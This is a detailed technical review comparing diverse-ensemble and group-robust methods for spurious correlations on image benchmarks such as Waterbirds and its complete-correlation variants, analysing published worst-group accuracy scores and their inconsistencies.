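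DivDis scores 53.4% on the vehicles, where chance is 50% and the upper bound is 68.7%. That covers less than a fifth of the available range, compared with about 60% on the house numbers and the clothing. The unlabeled data can't explain the low vehicle score. In collages with random pairings, four perfect classifiers would be pairwise independent, which minimizes the DivDis penalty. The vehicles are the hardest of the four pictures for this network to learn, and all four heads share its single small body.

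Image size affects the two methods very differently. The original collages are 16 pixels on a side, which leaves 8 by 8 pixels for each picture. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment at twice the width and height. Sixteen of Teney and colleagues' models now scored 99.8% on digits and between 49.6% and 52.0% on everything else, so the method no longer worked. The scores for DivDis with four heads barely changed, at 96.5%, 73.0%, 69.2% and 52.7%, so the sharper vehicles didn't help it either.

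*Predicting is not Understanding*, a follow-up paper by Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), explains why the input-gradient penalty is so fragile. They found that many of the models relied on just one or a few pixels. Two classifiers that use different pixels of the same digit have gradients that don't overlap, so they satisfy the penalty without using different pictures. More pixels mean more ways to do this. Teney et al. trained 1,024 models with a related penalty, based on the angle between gradients, and still got only 58.1% on house numbers.

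To address this, they add a second penalty on sensitivity to changes that natural images don't show, such as a change in a single pixel. This penalty requires a model of what the images look like, which they fit to unlabeled collages containing all the combinations, so the method loses its original advantage of needing only the training set. They then add a fine-tuning step that assigns each pixel to the model most sensitive to it. Each model trains further on its own pixels, with random values in place of the rest and both penalties switched off.

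With eight models, the new penalty alone gave 85.1% on house numbers, 61.1% on clothing and 62.1% on vehicles. Fine-tuning raised these to 90.9%, 81.4% and 67.4%, against upper bounds of 92.4%, 80.8% and 68.6% in the new experiments. So a collection of small networks can learn the vehicles nearly as well as a network with only the vehicles to learn, and the 53.4% from DivDis is due more to its method and shared network than to the data. Fine-tuning by pixel works on collages because each feature has its own corner of the image, but it could not separate a digit's color from its shape.

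## Waterbirds in its standard form

Every training image in the dominoes and collages fits the shortcut, so group-robust methods have no counterexamples to learn from. Standard Waterbirds contains 240 training images in which the background doesn't match the bird. Group-robust methods can use these images, which makes them a meaningful baseline for diverse ensembles.

### How the three splits differ

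The birds come from CUB, a collection of photographs with the bird's pixels marked, and the backgrounds come from Places, a collection of scenes. Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official test set and set aside a random 20% of the training images for validation. The background matches the bird in 95% of training images, but in the validation and test sets each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the counts.

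| Group | Training | Validation | Test | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 | 11.1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | 11.1% |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 | 100% |

The even backgrounds make worst-group scores more precise. An accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ images has a standard error of about $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For a score of 91.4% on 642 images, that is 1.1 points. If the test set had the training set's proportions, it would contain only about 68 waterbirds on land, and the same score would have a standard error of 3.4 points.

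The validation set is also unusually helpful, with 599 mismatched images, about two and a half times as many as the much larger training set. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a validation set would normally be a random part of the training data, which would make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier. A random set of 1,199 images would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, so a single image would change that group's accuracy by 7 points. Most of the methods in this section benefit from the balanced validation set. DivDis and D-BAT use its images as unlabeled target data, JTT and Group DRO use it for tuning, and DFR trains its last layer on it.

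### DivDis and the choice of settings

Lee and colleagues report two scores for DivDis on standard Waterbirds, one with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, and one with settings chosen by average accuracy, which doesn't. They compare these with scores that Liu and colleagues had published for three other methods. One of the three, CVaR DRO, minimizes the average loss over the hardest fraction of the training examples, regardless of group.

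| Method | Worst-group accuracy, tuned on worst group | Worst-group accuracy, tuned on average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 13.9 |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 33.9 |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 24.2 |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 4.6 |

With group labels for tuning, JTT scores 1.1 points higher than DivDis. Without them, DivDis scores 18.5 points higher than JTT, and LfF does worse than random guessing. DivDis therefore has the advantage of being easier to tune, but its best score is unremarkable.

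Average accuracy can be a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. In Sagawa and colleagues' main comparison, ordinary training had a higher average than Group DRO (97.0% against 93.5%) but a much lower worst-group accuracy (63.7% against 91.4%). These averages weight the groups by their training proportions, so the two mismatched groups together count for 5%. Raising accuracy on both of those groups from 60% to 90% would add only 1.5 points to the average, and losing 2 points on the matched groups would more than cancel that gain.

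An average over balanced data is a better guide, because mismatched images make up half of it. Lee and colleagues describe the "average" condition as one in which the user has labeled target data, and their target data are balanced. (Whether the other three methods had equally good tuning data is a separate question about fairness.)

Lee and colleagues also tested whether they could tune DivDis without labeled target data. They varied the weights of its two penalties, using four values of $\lambda_1$ from 1 to 1,000 and four values of $\lambda_2$ from 0.1 to 100. For each setting they measured average accuracy on held-out source data, and both average and worst-group accuracy on target data. The three measures rose and fell together, so the setting that did best on source data was also close to the best for the worst group. A user could then tune DivDis on source data alone and need target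 labels only to choose a head.

This makes sense if the disagreement penalty already pushes one head to rely on the bird at most reasonable settings. Tuning then only has to rule out settings that ruin the classifier, and source accuracy can detect those. JTT depends much more on its settings, because they determine which examples the second model trains on repeatedly and how often.

DivDis also needs an estimate of the label proportions in the target data, but the estimate can be rough. The true split in the validation set is 22% waterbirds and 78% landbirds. When Lee and colleagues set the ratio to 0.1, worst-group accuracy was still close to 80%.

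### Why D-BAT's 88.7% is a different kind of number

Pagliardini and colleagues report 88.7% for D-BAT on Waterbirds, against 86.0% for ERM. The 88.7% is an average over the test set, so it can't be compared directly with the 85.6% for DivDis and the 86.7% for JTT, which are worst-group accuracies.

For the test proportions in the first table, the average is

$$\text{average}=0.389\,(a_{LL}+a_{LW})+0.111\,(a_{WL}+a_{WW}),$$

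where $a_{LW}$ is the accuracy for landbirds on water, and so on. A classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong and every other image right would average 88.9%. That is slightly above D-BAT's score, with a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A classifier that got 88.7% of each group right would have the same average as D-BAT and a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. The average alone can't tell these cases apart.

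The ERM baseline gives a better idea of where D-BAT is likely to fall. Liu and colleagues' ordinary network averages 85.9% when its four group accuracies are weighted by the test proportions, almost exactly the 86.0% that Pagliardini and colleagues report for ERM. Liu and colleagues' network had a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%, so we would expect a network with a worst-group accuracy in the low 70s to average about 86%.

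D-BAT adds 2.7 points to the average accuracy. If the whole gain were spread evenly over the mismatched images, which are half the test set, accuracy on them would rise by 5.4 points. That would raise the worst-group accuracy of Liu and colleagues' network to about 78%. This is only an illustration, since D-BAT may have improved the two mismatched groups unequally or lost accuracy on the matched ones. But it shows that an average of 88.7% is compatible with a worst-group score well below JTT's.

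The comparison with ERM in the same paper is sounder, because both scores are averages on the same test images. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks for 300 epochs and averaged the results over three runs. They tried six weights for the disagreement penalty, from 1 down to 0.00001, and chose 0.0001 because it gave the highest validation accuracy averaged over the two models. The standard deviations were 0.2 points for D-BAT and 0.5 for ERM, so the gain of 2.7 points is unlikely to come from chance variation between runs.

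They also combined the two models' predictions instead of choosing between them. The pair scored 87.5%, below the better D-BAT model alone but above the 85.8% for a pair of ordinary networks. This is what one would expect if one D-BAT model relies more on the background than the other, because averaging brings some of its mistakes back. (Daniels and colleagues later re-ran both D-BAT and DivDis on Waterbirds.)

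### Group-robust scores in 2025 and 2026

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) and *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) both collect worst-group scores for many methods. The first paper also introduces a method called DPE, and the second introduces SAGE.

Besides these two, the table below includes five methods that are new here:

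- CnC trains a network to give similar internal features to images of the same class that seem to have different shortcuts.
- GAP fine-tunes an ordinary network with a prior that favors parameters that do well on every group. The prior comes from a small group-labeled dataset.
- AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that the original network handles badly.
- MaskTune hides the image regions that a trained network relies on most and then trains it further on the masked images.
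- DISC looks for human-interpretable concepts whose effect is unstable across different parts of the data, and changes the training data to reduce their influence.

| Method | Use of group labels | To and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 77.9 ± 3.0 | 73.2 ± 4.2 |
| LfF | Tuning | – | 78.0 |
| JTT | Tuning | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| CnC | Tuning | 88.5 ± 0.3 | 88.5 ± 0.3 |
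| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 91.4 ± 1.1 | 89.9 ± 0.6 |
| DFR | Last layer and tuning | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 92.9 ± 0.2 |
| GAP | Fine-tuning and tuning | 93.8 ± 0.1 | – |
| DPE | Ensemble and tuning | 94.1 ± 0.4 | – |
| DPE | Tuning only | 94.1 ± 0.2 | – |
| AFR | None in training | 90.4 ± 1.1 | – |
| MaskTune | None | – | 86.4 ± 1.9 |
| DISC | None | – | 88.7 ± 0.4 |
| SAGE | None | – | 89.5 ± 0.1 |

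DivDis scored 85.6% with group labels for tuning, 7.3 points below DFR and 8.5 below DPE. It scored 81.0% without group labels, which was far ahead of JTT and LfF in 2022, but SAGE now scores 8.5 points higher.

SAGE doesn't use the balanced validation set either. It clusters the training images by visual similarity, assuming that images with the same background tend to fall in the same cluster. It then adapts the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce new images for each cluster. It adds these to the training set, with most of them made for the rarest clusters. A second batch, spread evenly across the clusters, replaces the balanced data that DFR normally needs for its last layer. SAGE therefore relies on what the generator learned in pretraining instead of on group labels. DivDis has no generator, but it uses unlabeled images from the target distribution, which SAGE doesn't.

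*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) describes DivDis and D-BAT as methods for complete correlation that underperform when the correlation is weaker. The DivDis scores fit this description. One likely reason for the underperformance is that DivDis treats the 240 counterexamples like any other training images, while group-robust methods give them extra weight. Another is that the counterexamples make it harder for the heads to differ. Lee and colleagues note that DivDis won't find diverse classifiers when only one can achieve a low training loss. A classifier that uses only the background gets 5% of the Waterbirds training images wrong, so the source loss penalizes it, but only weakly.

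Small differences in the table mean little. Ordinary training alone has produced worst-group scores from 60.0%, in one of Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, to the 77.9% in the table. To and colleagues report 69.1% for an ERM network from an earlier benchmark. They trained their own network for longer and with more varied image cropping and flipping, and these changes alone raised the score by almost 9 points.

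Group DRO's score depends just as much on how researchers train it. Without strong regularization, Sagawa and colleagues got only 76.9%. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised this to 84.6%. The smallest group still had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. They therefore added a correction for group size to each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\left[\bar\ell_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right],$$

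where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$ and $C$ is an adjustable constant. The correction for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times as large as the one for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training concentrates on the small group even when its training loss is already fairly low. This raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings gave the 91.4% in the table. A simpler method that samples equally often from all four groups reached 88.0%.

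The uncertainties in the table don't all measure the same thing. The ± 1.1 for Group DRO in To and colleagues' column comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who calculated it from the number of test images with the formula given earlier. The ± 0.2 for DPE is the variation between training runs and leaves out the uncertainty from the limited number of test images. Because every method is tested on the same images, some of that uncertainty cancels when comparing methods, but a lead of less than a point is still weak evidence that one method is better.

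The 56 training images of waterbirds on land may not represent all such birds. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) argue in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that Group DRO protects against changes in how common each group is but not against changes within a group. Their version also protects against shifts in the features of each group's images, up to a distance of $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so the smallest group again gets the most protection. They built new train–test splits of standard benchmarks in which the minority groups differ between training and test. Existing robust methods did badly on these splits, and theirs did much better. A high score on the usual Waterbirds split may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model handles waterbirds on land that look different from the 56 in the training set.

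### Averaging diverse classifiers instead of choosing one

DPE, which has the highest score in the table, is also a diverse ensemble, but it has no step for choosing a head. To and colleagues first train a network by ERM and freeze everything except its last layer. They replace that layer with 15 small classifiers, each of which has one *prototype* per class, meaning a point in the network's feature space. A classifier gives an image a higher probability of belonging to a class the closer the image's features $f(x)$ are to that class's prototype:

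$$P_j(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-D(f(x),p_j^{(y)})\big)}{\sum_k \exp\!\big(-D(f(x),p_j^{(k)})\big)},$$

where $p_j^{(y)}$ is classifier $j$'s prototype for class $y$ and $D$ is a scaled distance. The final prediction is the class with the highest average probability over the 15 classifiers.

Two things make the classifiers differ. Each trains on its own random sample of the validation data, with equal numbers from each class. A penalty also pushes prototypes of the same class apart, and it is proportional to

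$$\sum_k\sum_{i\neq j}\big|\langle p_i^{(k)},p_j^{(k)}\rangle\big|,$$

which is zero when the prototypes for each class are at right angles to one another. DivDis and D-BAT reward different predictions on unlabeled images, whereas this penalty looks only at where the prototypes are. DPE therefore needs no unlabeled target data, but it does need labeled validation images.

To and colleagues describe one version of DPE as working without group labels. They trained its classifiers without group labels but chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on part of the validation set, which requires those labels. Using the labels this way probably made little difference on Waterbirds, because worst-group accuracy stayed between 93.6% and 94.5% when they varied the two main settings.

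The balanced validation set matters more. Group labels usually help because they let a method train on equal numbers from each group, but on Waterbirds, DPE scores 94.1% with or without them. As the first table shows, half the validation images of each type of bird have land backgrounds and half have water, so any sample with equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds is already balanced across the four groups, apart from chance. DFR likewise scores 89.0% with or without group labels in To and colleagues' experiments with the earlier benchmark's network. On CelebA, whose validation set isn't balanced in this way, group labels improved both methods. With a validation set as skewed as the Waterbirds training set, DPE would probably score below 94.1% without group labels.

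Diversity contributes less to DPE's headline score than one might expect. To and colleagues trained three standard kinds of ensemble on the same features, with group-balanced samples. Two reached 92.1% and the third 93.7%, so DPE leads by 0.4 to 2 points. Using 15 prototypes per class instead of one raised worst-group accuracy by a relative 3.7%, averaged over Waterbirds and three other datasets, and increasing the number to 40 brought no further gain. The underlying network matters about as much. DPE scored 91.0% on the earlier benchmark's network, about 3 points lower than on To and colleagues' own.

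Averaging works for DPE because each of its classifiers is trained on data in which the background doesn't help predict the label. DivDis and D-BAT train their ensemble members on the skewed source data, and if the method succeeds, one member relies on the background. Averaging it in would bring the shortcut back, so these methods have to choose among their members instead.

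## Waterbirds with every counterexample removed

The group-robust methods score highly on standard Waterbirds because of 240 training images in which the background doesn't match the bird. Lee and colleagues deleted those images and called the result Waterbirds-CC. DivDis has its largest published lead over the group-robust methods on this dataset. Its lead over ordinary training (ERM) is harder to determine, because papers report ERM worst-group accuracies from 7% to 46% on datasets that all fit the same description.

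### What the deletion leaves

Removing the counterexamples shrinks the training set by only 5%, to 4,555 images, all of them landbirds on land or waterbirds on water. Lee and colleagues left the validation and test sets unchanged.

DivDis still uses the balanced validation images as its unlabeled target data, so it trains on images of the deleted combinations, but without their bird labels. The mix rate stays at 50%, and *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that the scores of such methods depend heavily on this rate.

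### Why reweighting stops working

Group DRO, JTT, LfF and CVaR DRO choose their weights in different ways, but at each step of training they all reduce a weighted sum of losses:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),\qquad w_i\ge 0.$$

On the standard training set, the background-only classifier gets 5% of the images wrong. If every group receives the same total weight, these errors carry 50% of the weight, so reweighting strongly penalizes relying on the background. On Waterbirds-CC, the classifier makes no errors. Its loss is close to zero on every image, so its weighted loss is close to zero whatever the weights are. The same is true of a perfect bird classifier, so no choice of weights can favor one over the other.

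For Group DRO, the background labels have become redundant. "Landbirds on land" now means all the landbirds, and "waterbirds on water" means all the waterbirds, so the objective reduces to

$$\min_\theta\,\max\big(\bar\ell_{\text{landbirds}},\ \bar\ell_{\text{waterbirds}}\big),$$

which only balances the two classes. The correction for group size still gives extra weight to the smaller group, but the smaller group is now the waterbirds on water. Their correction is 1.8 times that of the landbirds, and a network can satisfy it by getting better at recognizing water.

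Balancing the classes may still help a little. Ordinary training uses 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, which biases the network toward "landbird" when an image is ambiguous. When a waterbird is on land, the background adds to this bias. Balancing removes the effect of the class ratio but not that of the background.

The errors that JTT still collects, which might include a duck on a lake with trees filling most of the frame, may be of some use. Repeating such images could push the second model slightly toward using the bird, because their backgrounds are a poor guide to the label. The argument about zero loss assumes a perfect background classifier, but real networks sometimes mistake a lake for a forest. These mistakes give JTT and LfF some useful training signal, though far less than the 240 deleted images did.

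DFR still has counterexamples if its separate balanced dataset includes birds on mismatched backgrounds. If that dataset comes from the source data, which has no such images, DFR can balance only the classes.

### The published scores

Lee and colleagues report these results, with DivDis using two heads:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
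| ERM | 7.0 ± 1.5% | 60.5 ± 1.6% |
| JTT | 26.5 ± 1.4% | 44.6 ± 1.9% |
| Group DRO | 47.1 ± 8.9% | 55.6 ± 4.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4 ± 1.9% | 87.6 ± 1.4% |

Removing the 240 counterexamples, which make up 5% of the training images, lowers JTT's score by about 60 points, from 86.7% on standard Waterbirds to 26.5%. DivDis's score falls by about 3 points, from 85.6%. DivDis evidently gained little from the counterexamples, which fits its middling rank on the standard dataset.

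ERM's scores are close to those of a classifier that uses only the background (0% and 50%). Group DRO's are odder. Its worst-group score is 40 points above ERM's, but its average is lower, and the two numbers together limit how well it can have done on the easiest images. Every group's accuracy is at least the worst-group accuracy $w$, and landbirds on land are 38.9% of the test set. If $A$ is the average over the test set, then

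$$a_{LL}\le\frac{A-0.611\,w}{0.389}=\frac{0.556-0.611\times 0.471}{0.389}\approx 0.69.$$

The Group DRO network had barely learned its training task. It got at most 69% of the landbirds on land right, or 81% if the published average counts the four groups equally. These images look just like three-quarters of its training data, and an ordinary network gets 99% of them right.

One possible cause is the rule for when to stop training. An untrained network that guesses at random gets about 50% in every group. Once it learns the background, its accuracy on the mismatched groups drops far below 50%. A rule that keeps the version with the best worst-group validation accuracy would tend to keep one from very early in training. Lee and colleagues don't state their rule, so this is only a guess. But the 47.1% looks more like near-random guessing than partial success at ignoring the background.

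JTT's average of 44.6% is worse than random guessing. This row may be unreliable, because the same four JTT numbers and their spreads appear under a CelebA task in another table of the paper, probably through a copying error.

### What each part of DivDis contributes

Compared with ERM, DivDis adds a second classifier, a few target labels, unlabeled target images and two penalties. Lee and colleagues tested versions that lack some of these additions, but each version has two heads or two networks.

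| Version | What it tests | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | Does a second network help by itself? | 34.8 ± 1.0% |
| Plain ensemble with head selection | Do target labels help if the networks aren't diverse? | 36.0 ± 1.2% |
| Teney and colleagues' method | Does a diversity penalty help without target images? | 33.4 ± 1.6% |
| DivDis without the label-proportion penalty | Is the mutual-information penalty enough? | 77.5 ± 4.7% |
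| DivDis | | 82.4 ± 1.9% |

Head selection adds only 1.2 points to the plain ensemble. Its two networks have different random starts but both rely on the background, so choosing between them with target labels can only pick the slightly better of two poor networks. The same step works for DivDis because it has a good head to select.

The input-gradient method of Teney and colleagues does no better than the plain ensemble. The test is weaker than it looks because Lee and colleagues used their own implementation and only two models, while Teney and colleagues needed many more models on the collages.

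DivDis keeps most of its advantage without the label-proportion penalty, so the mutual-information penalty accounts for most of it. Average accuracy barely changes, from 87.6% to 87.2%, but worst-group accuracy falls by 4.9 points and varies more between runs. We would expect this pattern if some heads output "landbird" too often, a mild form of the loophole the label-proportion penalty is meant to close. Waterbirds on land are 11% of the test images, so losing 4.9 points on them alone would lower the average by about 0.5 points, close to the reported drop of 0.4.

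The table doesn't include a method that trains on the unlabeled images without making the heads disagree. Lee and colleagues tested one on chest X-rays, where the chest drain is the shortcut for a collapsed lung. The method was pseudo-labeling, in which a network trains on its own predictions for the unlabeled images. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, using only the sick patients without a drain. ERM scored 0.717, pseudo-labeling 0.721 and DivDis 0.737. Disagreement therefore helped more than the extra images did, though all three scores are close and the X-ray shortcut is much weaker than a complete correlation.

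### Four labels against 128

Someone who labels a few target images could also add them to the training set or use them for DFR. Lee and colleagues compared these uses at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 labeled target images. The ERM baseline adds the images, all from the two deleted groups, to the Waterbirds-CC training set. The DFR baseline trains on Waterbirds-CC, then refits the last layer on the same number of images, split equally among the groups. DivDis uses its labels only to choose between two trained heads.

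With active querying, its default, DivDis had a higher worst-group accuracy using 4 labels than either baseline, ERM or DFR, had using 128. With random querying, DivDis was still substantially more label-efficient than both.

An idealized case suggests why random querying can work with so few labels. If a perfect bird head and a perfect background head agree on half the target images, the chance that none of four random images separates them is $(1/2)^4$, or about 6%. With eight images, it is 0.4%. Real heads misclassify some images, so both kinds of querying need some extra labels.

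It isn't surprising that ERM with 128 images scored below DivDis. Adding back all 240 deleted images would recreate the standard training set, on which ordinary networks reach about 73%, still below DivDis.

DFR is the stronger competitor to DivDis. It scores about 93% on standard Waterbirds when it can use a large balanced part of the validation set, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks trained without counterexamples still contain good bird features. With several hundred labels, DFR would probably outperform DivDis. It does worse with small sets because it has to fit a weight for every feature in the last layer, whereas DivDis only has to pick one of two heads.

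The two baselines also need labels for both the bird and the background in each image to build their sets, while DivDis needs only the bird labels. But DivDis has already trained on 1,199 unlabeled target images that the baselines don't use.

### Waterbirds-100%

Other researchers test complete correlation on a dataset called Waterbirds-100%. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues introduced it in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022), where they call the standard version "Waterbirds-95%". Later papers that use Waterbirds-100% include *AIM* (2025). The most useful scores come from *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), by Liu, Liu and colleagues (not the Liu and colleagues who introduced JTT). They ran many group-robust methods on both versions and introduced their own, SupER. GALS is the method from Petryk and colleagues,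 and "group reweighting" gives rare groups more weight in the loss.

| Method | Waterbirds-95%, worst group | Waterbirds-100%, worst group | Waterbirds-100%, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.9 ± 1.5% | 46.4 ± 6.9% | 74.8 ± 3.0% |
| DFR | 89.7 ± 2.4% | 48.2 ± 0.4% | 76.4 ± 0.2% |
| GALS | 75.4 ± 2.2% | 55.0 ± 5.5% | 79.7 ± 0.4% |
| Group reweighting | 89.3 ± 1.5% | 56.4 ± 2.3% | 78.6 ± 0.8% |
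| Group DRO | 87.2 ± 1.3% | 56.5 ± 1.4% | 79.4 ± 0.3% |
| CVaR DRO | 73.1 ± 7.1% | 58.0 ± 2.2% | 79.0 ± 1.2% |
| JTT | 86.4 ± 1.0% | 61.3 ± 5.5% | 79.7 ± 3.0% |
| LfF | 79.1 ± 2.5% | 61.5 ± 2.8% | 80.6 ± 1.2% |
| CnC | 86.5 ± 5.9% | 62.1 ± 0.9% | 81.9 ± 1.5% |
| SupER | 84.4 ± 2.3% | 79.7 ± 1.7% | 85.0 ± 1.4% |

None of these methods trains on unlabeled target images, and all have much higher average accuracy than random guessing. Group DRO and group reweighting, two of the best methods on the standard version, fall by more than 30 points and score within 0.1 points of each other. This is consistent with the earlier argument, since both methods just balance the classes when only two groups are left. Balancing seems to add about 10 points over ERM here.

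JTT, LfF and CnC, which look for difficult examples, score a few points higher still. They may benefit from images with misleading backgrounds, like the duck among the trees. JTT's 61.3% is 34.8 points above the 26.5% that Lee and colleagues report. Even so, CnC, the best of these methods, scores 20 points below DivDis on Waterbirds-CC.

### Why the ERM scores disagree

Ordinary training (ERM) scores 46.4% in one paper and 7.0% in another. Results from other experiments fall in between, including one from Lee and colleagues themselves. The plain ensemble with head selection, which keeps the better of two ordinarily trained networks, scored 36.0%. It could not have done so if such networks scored 7.0% with a spread of 1.5 points.

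The plain ensemble's 34.8% also implies that the ERM row and the ensemble rows come from different training setups, a difference the paper doesn't explain. An average of two predictions can be right only if at least one of them is right, so the ensemble's accuracy on any group can't exceed the sum of its members' accuracies. Two networks that each get 7% of the same group right could reach at most 14% on it together.

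In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) deleted the same two groups from the training set and trained ERM again.

| Source of the ERM score | Training set | Network and stopping rule | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, main comparison | Groups deleted | Not stated | 7.0 ± 1.5% |
| Roder and Schweighofer | Groups deleted | Pretrained ResNet-50, best average validation accuracy | 33.4 ± 4.4% |
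| Lee and colleagues, better of two networks | Groups deleted | Not stated | 36.0 ± 1.2% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | No counterexamples | Pretrained on ImageNet | 38.4% |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Waterbirds-100% | ResNet-50, probably best worst-group validation accuracy | 46.4 ± 6.9% |

*Pretraining* could explain a score as low as 7.0%. A network that starts from random weights has to learn what birds look like from 4,555 images, while the background is easy to learn. ImageNet pretraining gives it bird features from the start. But most Waterbirds experiments use pretrained networks, and the code that Lee and colleagues released builds on the Group DRO code for these experiments. DivDis could hardly have reached 82.4% without pretraining. If the ERM network lacked it, the comparison would be unfair, but nothing in the paper establishes that. (Other groups have since re-run DivDis with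 different pretrained networks.)

The *stopping rule* matters because a network's reliance on the background can change during training. Liu, Liu and colleagues stopped training SupER when its worst-group validation accuracy peaked. They say they did this for a fair comparison with earlier work, which suggests that the other methods used the same rule. The rule requires group labels, and it selects the point in training when the network does best on the mismatched images.

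Roder and Schweighofer's rule used no group labels, and their validation set probably contained few mismatched images too. Heavy image augmentation left ERM's validation accuracy about the same but lowered its average test accuracy from 68.4% to 61.5%. A validation set with balanced backgrounds should have shown much of that drop. Neither stopping nor tuning can detect reliance on the background with this kind of validation data. In Roder and Schweighofer's experiment, Group DRO scored 27.6% and DFR 15.1%, both below ERM, but both scored above ERM in the experiments of Liu, Liu and colleagues.

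An experiment by Petryk and colleagues suggests how much the validation labels can matter. They kept the Waterbirds-100% training images but relabeled the validation and test images by background, so that the background became the intended feature. An ordinary pretrained ResNet-50 then got at least 72.9% of every group right. On mismatched images, the correct background label is the wrong bird label, so the same network would score at most 27.1% on either mismatched group as a bird classifier. Liu, Liu and colleagues judged their ERM network by how well it classified the bird, and it scored 46.4% on its worst group. The two networks come from different papers, so other details differ, but the training labels were the same for both tasks, so the researchers could only use the validation labels to decide which kind of network to keep.

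The images also differ. Liu, Liu and colleagues list 1,101 waterbirds and 3,694 landbirds in the Waterbirds-100% training set. The total, 4,795, matches the standard training set, so whoever built the 100% version probably pasted the birds onto new backgrounds instead of deleting the mismatched images. The test images seem to differ too. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, can classify birds "zero-shot", meaning without training on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 41.6% on the 95% version and 47.9% on the 100% version. Zero-shot CLIP doesn't use either training set, so the test images must have changed, unless the researchers used different prompts.

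This may also help explain why Liu, Liu and colleagues have the lowest ERM score on standard Waterbirds, of the papers in the last table that report one, but the highest under complete correlation. Their ERM network loses 18.5 points between the two versions, compared with 41.5 for Roder and Schweighofer's. A better network wouldn't explain this pattern, because it would have scored higher on both versions. An easier test set and a more favorable stopping rule would raise the Waterbirds-100% score in particular, though nobody has tested how much each contributes.

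The 7.0% is therefore the outlier. A pretrained network with ordinary training more likely scores between 33% and 46%, and Lee and colleagues got about 35% in their own ablations. Compared with that 35%, DivDis still makes a very large gain over ordinary training, but it is about 46 points rather than 75.

### Showing the network where the bird is

A user can also make up for the missing counterexamples without DivDis. Knowing that the task is about birds can be enough to choose between the bird and the background, because the source images show which pixels belong to the bird.

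GALS gets this information from CLIP. Given the phrase "a photo of a bird", CLIP produces a heat map of the relevant part of each training image. GALS then penalizes a classifier for being sensitive to pixels outside that region. Petryk and colleagues reported that GALS beat their next-best method by 15 points on the worst group of Waterbirds-100%, and that the next-best method beat class reweighting by about 7. Liu, Liu and colleagues didn't reproduce the gain. In their experiments, GALS scored 55.0%, slightly below group reweighting, which amounts to class reweighting on this dataset.

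SupER, the best method in Liu, Liu and colleagues' comparison, also uses CLIP's heat maps, with the prompt "a bird". It splits the network's features into two parts and trains a classifier on each. One classifier's heat map is trained to match CLIP's map of the bird, and the other's to match everything else. At test time, SupER keeps only the bird classifier. Like DivDis, it fits two classifiers to the same labels and uses an extra loss to make them rely on different features. Because the prompt determines in advance which classifier to keep, SupER doesn't need unlabeled target images or target labels to choose between them. It does use group-labeled validation images to decide when to stop training.

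SupER scores 79.7%, which is 17.6 points above CnC and close to DivDis's 82.4% on the other version of the dataset. Its accuracy also varies much less across the four groups, with a standard deviation of 4 points compared with 28 for ERM. CLIP's ability to classify birds can't explain these results, since CLIP locates birds much more reliably than it classifies them and scored only 48.8% on the worst group even after fine-tuning on Waterbirds-100%.

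To estimate the best possible score, Liu, Liu and colleagues also trained and tested a network on images with the backgrounds removed. It reached 83.0% on the worst group, and by that estimate SupER and DivDis are close to the best possible score. But several methods beat the corresponding estimate on standard Waterbirds. Liu, Liu and colleagues suspect this is because researchers have overfitted to the benchmark. The estimate may also be too low, since networks that Kirichenko and colleagues trained without counterexamples got 94% on images with gray backgrounds.

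Roder and Schweighofer's results support the higher figure. Their method, AutoBackSwap, creates the missing counterexamples by pasting birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. People mark which patches of 287 images contain the bird, and a second network learns from these to separate bird from background in the rest of the training set. An image generator fills the holes left where the birds were removed. The method needs no background labels because, under complete correlation, the class label already identifies the background.

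AutoBackSwap reached about 92% on the worst group with both minority groups deleted. An older method by Chang and colleagues, which uses exact outlines of the bird in every training image, reached 79.1% in the same experiments. Even filling the holes crudely, such as with the image's average color, lowered AutoBackSwap's score by only a few points. Roder and Schweighofer also tested Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, without training it on Waterbirds. They instructed it to ignore the background, and it scored 70.6%, well above every group-robust method in either paper's complete-correlation results.

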